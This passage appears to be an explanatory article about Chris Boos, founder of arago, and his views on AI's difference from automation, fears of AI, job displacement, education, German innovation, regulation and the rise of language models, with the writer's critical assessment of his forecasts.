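It is hard to say how much office work AI had taken over by 2026. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *3 Jahre ChatGPT*, a review by a German political foundation about three years after the chatbot's launch, found that its use in the German economy was still incomplete, but a firm can adopt a chatbot without automating much. Almato's figure of 41 percent for DATAGROUP's service desk is closer to Boos's field and about half of what he forecast, but it covers only one department.

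The foundation attributed the incomplete use partly to a poor fit between an American language model and German routines, laws and business models. Boos argued that existing processes made it possible for AI to take over the work, but such processes can also hinder the use of AI.

### Why AI needs human experience

In FIPP's interview *The difference between artificial intelligence and automation*, given at a media industry conference in Berlin in 2018, Boos distinguished AI from earlier automation. He said a factory suits work that repeats exactly, whereas AI reproduces "the knowledge of people who are already doing things really well". He called applying knowledge from one field in another the "Holy Grail". As an example, he said arago had used what its software learned about placing cities in the strategy game Civilization to choose real estate for an investment fund, but he didn't mention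 how the investments performed.

He made the same point more strongly that August in Deutsche Telekom's *Video interview with Chris Boos, CEO and founder of Arago*. He said AI can find new solutions, but only from experience that people have had first.

That was true of arago's software, but not of all AI even then. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner. Few business tasks have either, so Boos's claim was more reasonable for his customers' work.

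### Fear of machines

Boos told Deutsche Telekom that the fear of robots that want to kill everyone was "nonsense". He saw no evidence for it and no reason why machines would want to. He also thought the fear distracted people from the economic changes they should be discussing.

Boos talked to Fersht about the singularity, the idea that AI will one day surpass people and develop beyond their control. He said that copying the brain's electrical network would not produce a conscious being, just as building a dinosaur's skeleton does not produce a dinosaur. The brain also has a chemical system and perhaps a quantum mechanical one, he said, and nobody knows what consciousness is. He therefore thought it was far too early to talk about "killer AIs". He did not rule out a superintelligent AI, but did not expect one soon.

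Part of his calculation was wrong. He said that a large artificial network had about a million nodes and the brain 84 billion neurons, and that Moore's law would close the gap by 2019. Under Moore's law, the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, so getting from one million to 84 billion, which takes more than 16 doublings, would take over 30 years. The mistake doesn't weaken his conclusion, since a slower pace would put a copy of the brain even further off.

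A bigger problem with Boos's question about why machines would want to kill people is that a machine can be dangerous without consciousness or a wish to kill. Researchers who worry about AI risk mostly fear a capable system that pursues a badly chosen goal and does harm in the process.

Boos is sceptical about artificial minds. When he told Fersht that he and his uncle had set up arago to research "general AI", he meant a single engine that could automate many kinds of work. The Bad Homburg slides likewise distinguish "horizontal AI", which works across fields, from "sci-fi stories".

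Boos has said little else about catastrophic risk. it-sa 365's *Special Keynote with Chris Boos* (2021), which announced his October keynote at an IT security trade fair, mentions "ever changing security challenges" and the possibility that people will end up in "a big mess", but gives no details. His clearest remarks on the subject predate ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to what he thinks now.

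### Freed time or lost jobs

Speakers' agencies advertise a talk by Boos on the future of work with the claim that AI could take over almost any job within a few decades. The claim appears in Hirschfeld & Heide's *Hans-Christian Boos* (in German) and Expert Marketplace's *Hans-Christian (Chris) Boos* (in English). Neither listing is dated, but both present him as a member of the Digitalrat, so the text was probably written between 2018 and 2021. The claim is not a direct quotation, though Hirschfeld & Heide notes that providers supply their own descriptions. Both agencies also advertise a talk with the promise that AI will give people more time for education, relationships and the environment.

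Boos told Deutsche Telekom that there would still be plenty to do even if machines did everything people do today. He compared AI to the steam engine, which was good for humankind in the end but forced people through a difficult change from one economy to another. In Bad Homburg, he described two kinds of future work: making other people happy, and creating new things as artists, inventors or pioneers.

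This hope depends on employers, who decide what happens to the time that software saves. If a program takes over half the tasks of an insurer's claims staff, the insurer can give everyone more interesting work or employ half as many people. The second choice cuts costs at once. Boos himself told Roland Berger that companies should start with efficiency projects. He wanted the savings to give them time and money to find new business models, which he said AI could not do for them. But a company could just as well pay the savings out to its owners.

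The comparison with the steam engine also works less well if AI can do almost any job. Workers displaced by steam power could move into work that steam engines could not do, but a sufficiently capable AI could do many of the new jobs as well. These might include some creative jobs, since AI systems already write, draw and compose. In the magazine cover story *99 %* (Kromp and Gulnerits, 2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy warns that AI and robots could replace 99 percent of all jobs within a few years.

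On one of his 2019 slides, Boos collected forecasts of US job losses that ranged from 3.4 million to 80 million, for various dates up to 2035. On another, he called the transition the main challenge.

Boos came closest to answering the objection in *Von der Steinzeit bis ins Weltall*, a 2021 interview with the housing industry magazine Wohnungswirtschaft heute. He said that automation creates free time almost by itself, but that people can use it creatively only if they get a job that calls for creativity. He added that employers must not simply pocket the short-term savings.

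Boos conceded most of the objection by agreeing that the benefit depends on what employers do, but he gave them no reason to act as he hoped. He had told Deutsche Telekom that society was responsible for people whose jobs disappear and should not waste their experience, but he didn't propose who would pay for this. The Swiss ethicist Peter Kirchschläger is more specific in Kromp and Gulnerits's article, arguing that society will need a new model that includes a basic income if paid work disappears.

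### Education and innovation in Germany

Boos wanted schools to prepare people for these changes with a broad education. He told Deutsche Telekom that philosophy was as important as programming, and he wrote on a 2019 slide that specialisation was no longer the best way to build a career. In 2021 he predicted that lifelong learning would return within 20 years. He thought technology would play only a supporting part, because learning depends on curiosity and contact with other people.

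His slogan for the economy was that Germany needed a "welcoming culture for innovation". *Willkommenskultur*, the German word for "welcoming culture", had become famous during the arrival of refugees in 2015. Boos told Roland Berger that if the country tried to keep AI out, it would leave the G20, the group of major economies, within five years. Germany is still a member, but it never tried to keep AI out, so the prediction went untested. He was probably exaggerating for effect, since countries don't drop out of the G20 when their economies shrink.

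By 2021 his criticism was more precise. He told Wohnungswirtschaft heute that Europe was not behind in AI research and had produced almost all the basic findings. That overstates Europe's part, since much of the early work took place in the United States and Canada. His complaint about funding is more convincing. He said young AI companies could find early investors but later had to sell because Europeans expected immediate revenue and profit. arago itself had needed an American investor to expand abroad.

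Boos thought Europe was weakest at using AI. Its companies ran their existing processes so well that they used AI only to improve them, and tried bigger changes only in pilots and prototypes. This had annoyed him for years. When Fersht asked what he would do if he ruled AI for a week, Boos said he would ban pilots in companies and make them use the systems straight away. This rule would suit suppliers, because customers would buy products before knowing whether they work.

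### Regulation

In the Deutsche Telekom interview, Boos said that Europeans should regulate when a problem arises rather than think one up beforehand. He argued that rules against imagined problems, like walls around things that don't exist, often have unexpected consequences. The interview appeared in the month he joined the Digitalrat.

Waiting lets lawmakers see what has gone wrong before they write the rule. It works best when the damage is small or reversible. If a system wrongly rejects thousands of job applicants before anyone notices, a later law will not undo those rejections.

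Boos also preferred agreement on common values to ethical rules set by law. He said that a machine that behaves like a racist has copied somebody's behaviour, so people should discuss that behaviour with each other instead of debating the morals of machines. Such prejudice does often come from people, but a company can use one program to assess every job applicant, which spreads the prejudice much further than a single manager could.

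The EU has since passed the AI Act, which regulates some uses of AI in advance. Boos had warned against something close to this, but his view of the law itself is unclear.

### Language models and "Real AI"

Boos was wrong about the near future of machine learning. He told Fersht that people were making an old mistake by treating one method, deep learning, as the answer to everything. He said it would reach its limits when the data ran out, and he expected the bubble to burst in early 2019. Instead, deep learning produced the language models behind ChatGPT. He had also called language one of the hardest parts of AI, because machines lacked the context to understand it and could not "yet" learn its meaning from data. People still dispute whether language models understand anything, but the models can handle much of the open-ended conversation that he thought was beyond the chatbots of the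 time.

Boos's most recent known position comes from Almato (2026), the programme of a company conference that June, where he was to give a keynote called "Beyond GenAI: The Rise of Real AI". According to the talk's summary, large language models have sped up the adoption of AI, but companies still struggle to turn it into measurable value. The summary uses "real AI" to mean systems built for a specific purpose and closely integrated into an organisation's work. It was written before the talk, and Almato sells systems of this kind.

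Almato's *AI Day Ingelheim 2025* (2025) describes Boos as managing director of Almato AI, but the 2026 programme calls him an "AI Entrepreneur", so he may have given up that post. According to the same programme, he now works with governments, armed forces and intelligence services as well as companies.

Boos's views seem to have changed less than the technology. In 2018 he objected to treating deep learning as the whole of AI, and in 2026 he was due to argue that language models are not enough. He is still impatient with experiments. The main difference is that he now starts from language models, which handle the kind of work he once left out of his forecast.

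Other speakers at the conference addressed Europe's digital independence, which Almato also uses as a selling point for Bardioc. Boos's own view on this is less clear. In 2019 he called for a European "3rd way" in AI, but he described it as a set of values, such as "community before self" and "facts before opinions", rather than a plan for European chips, data centres or models.
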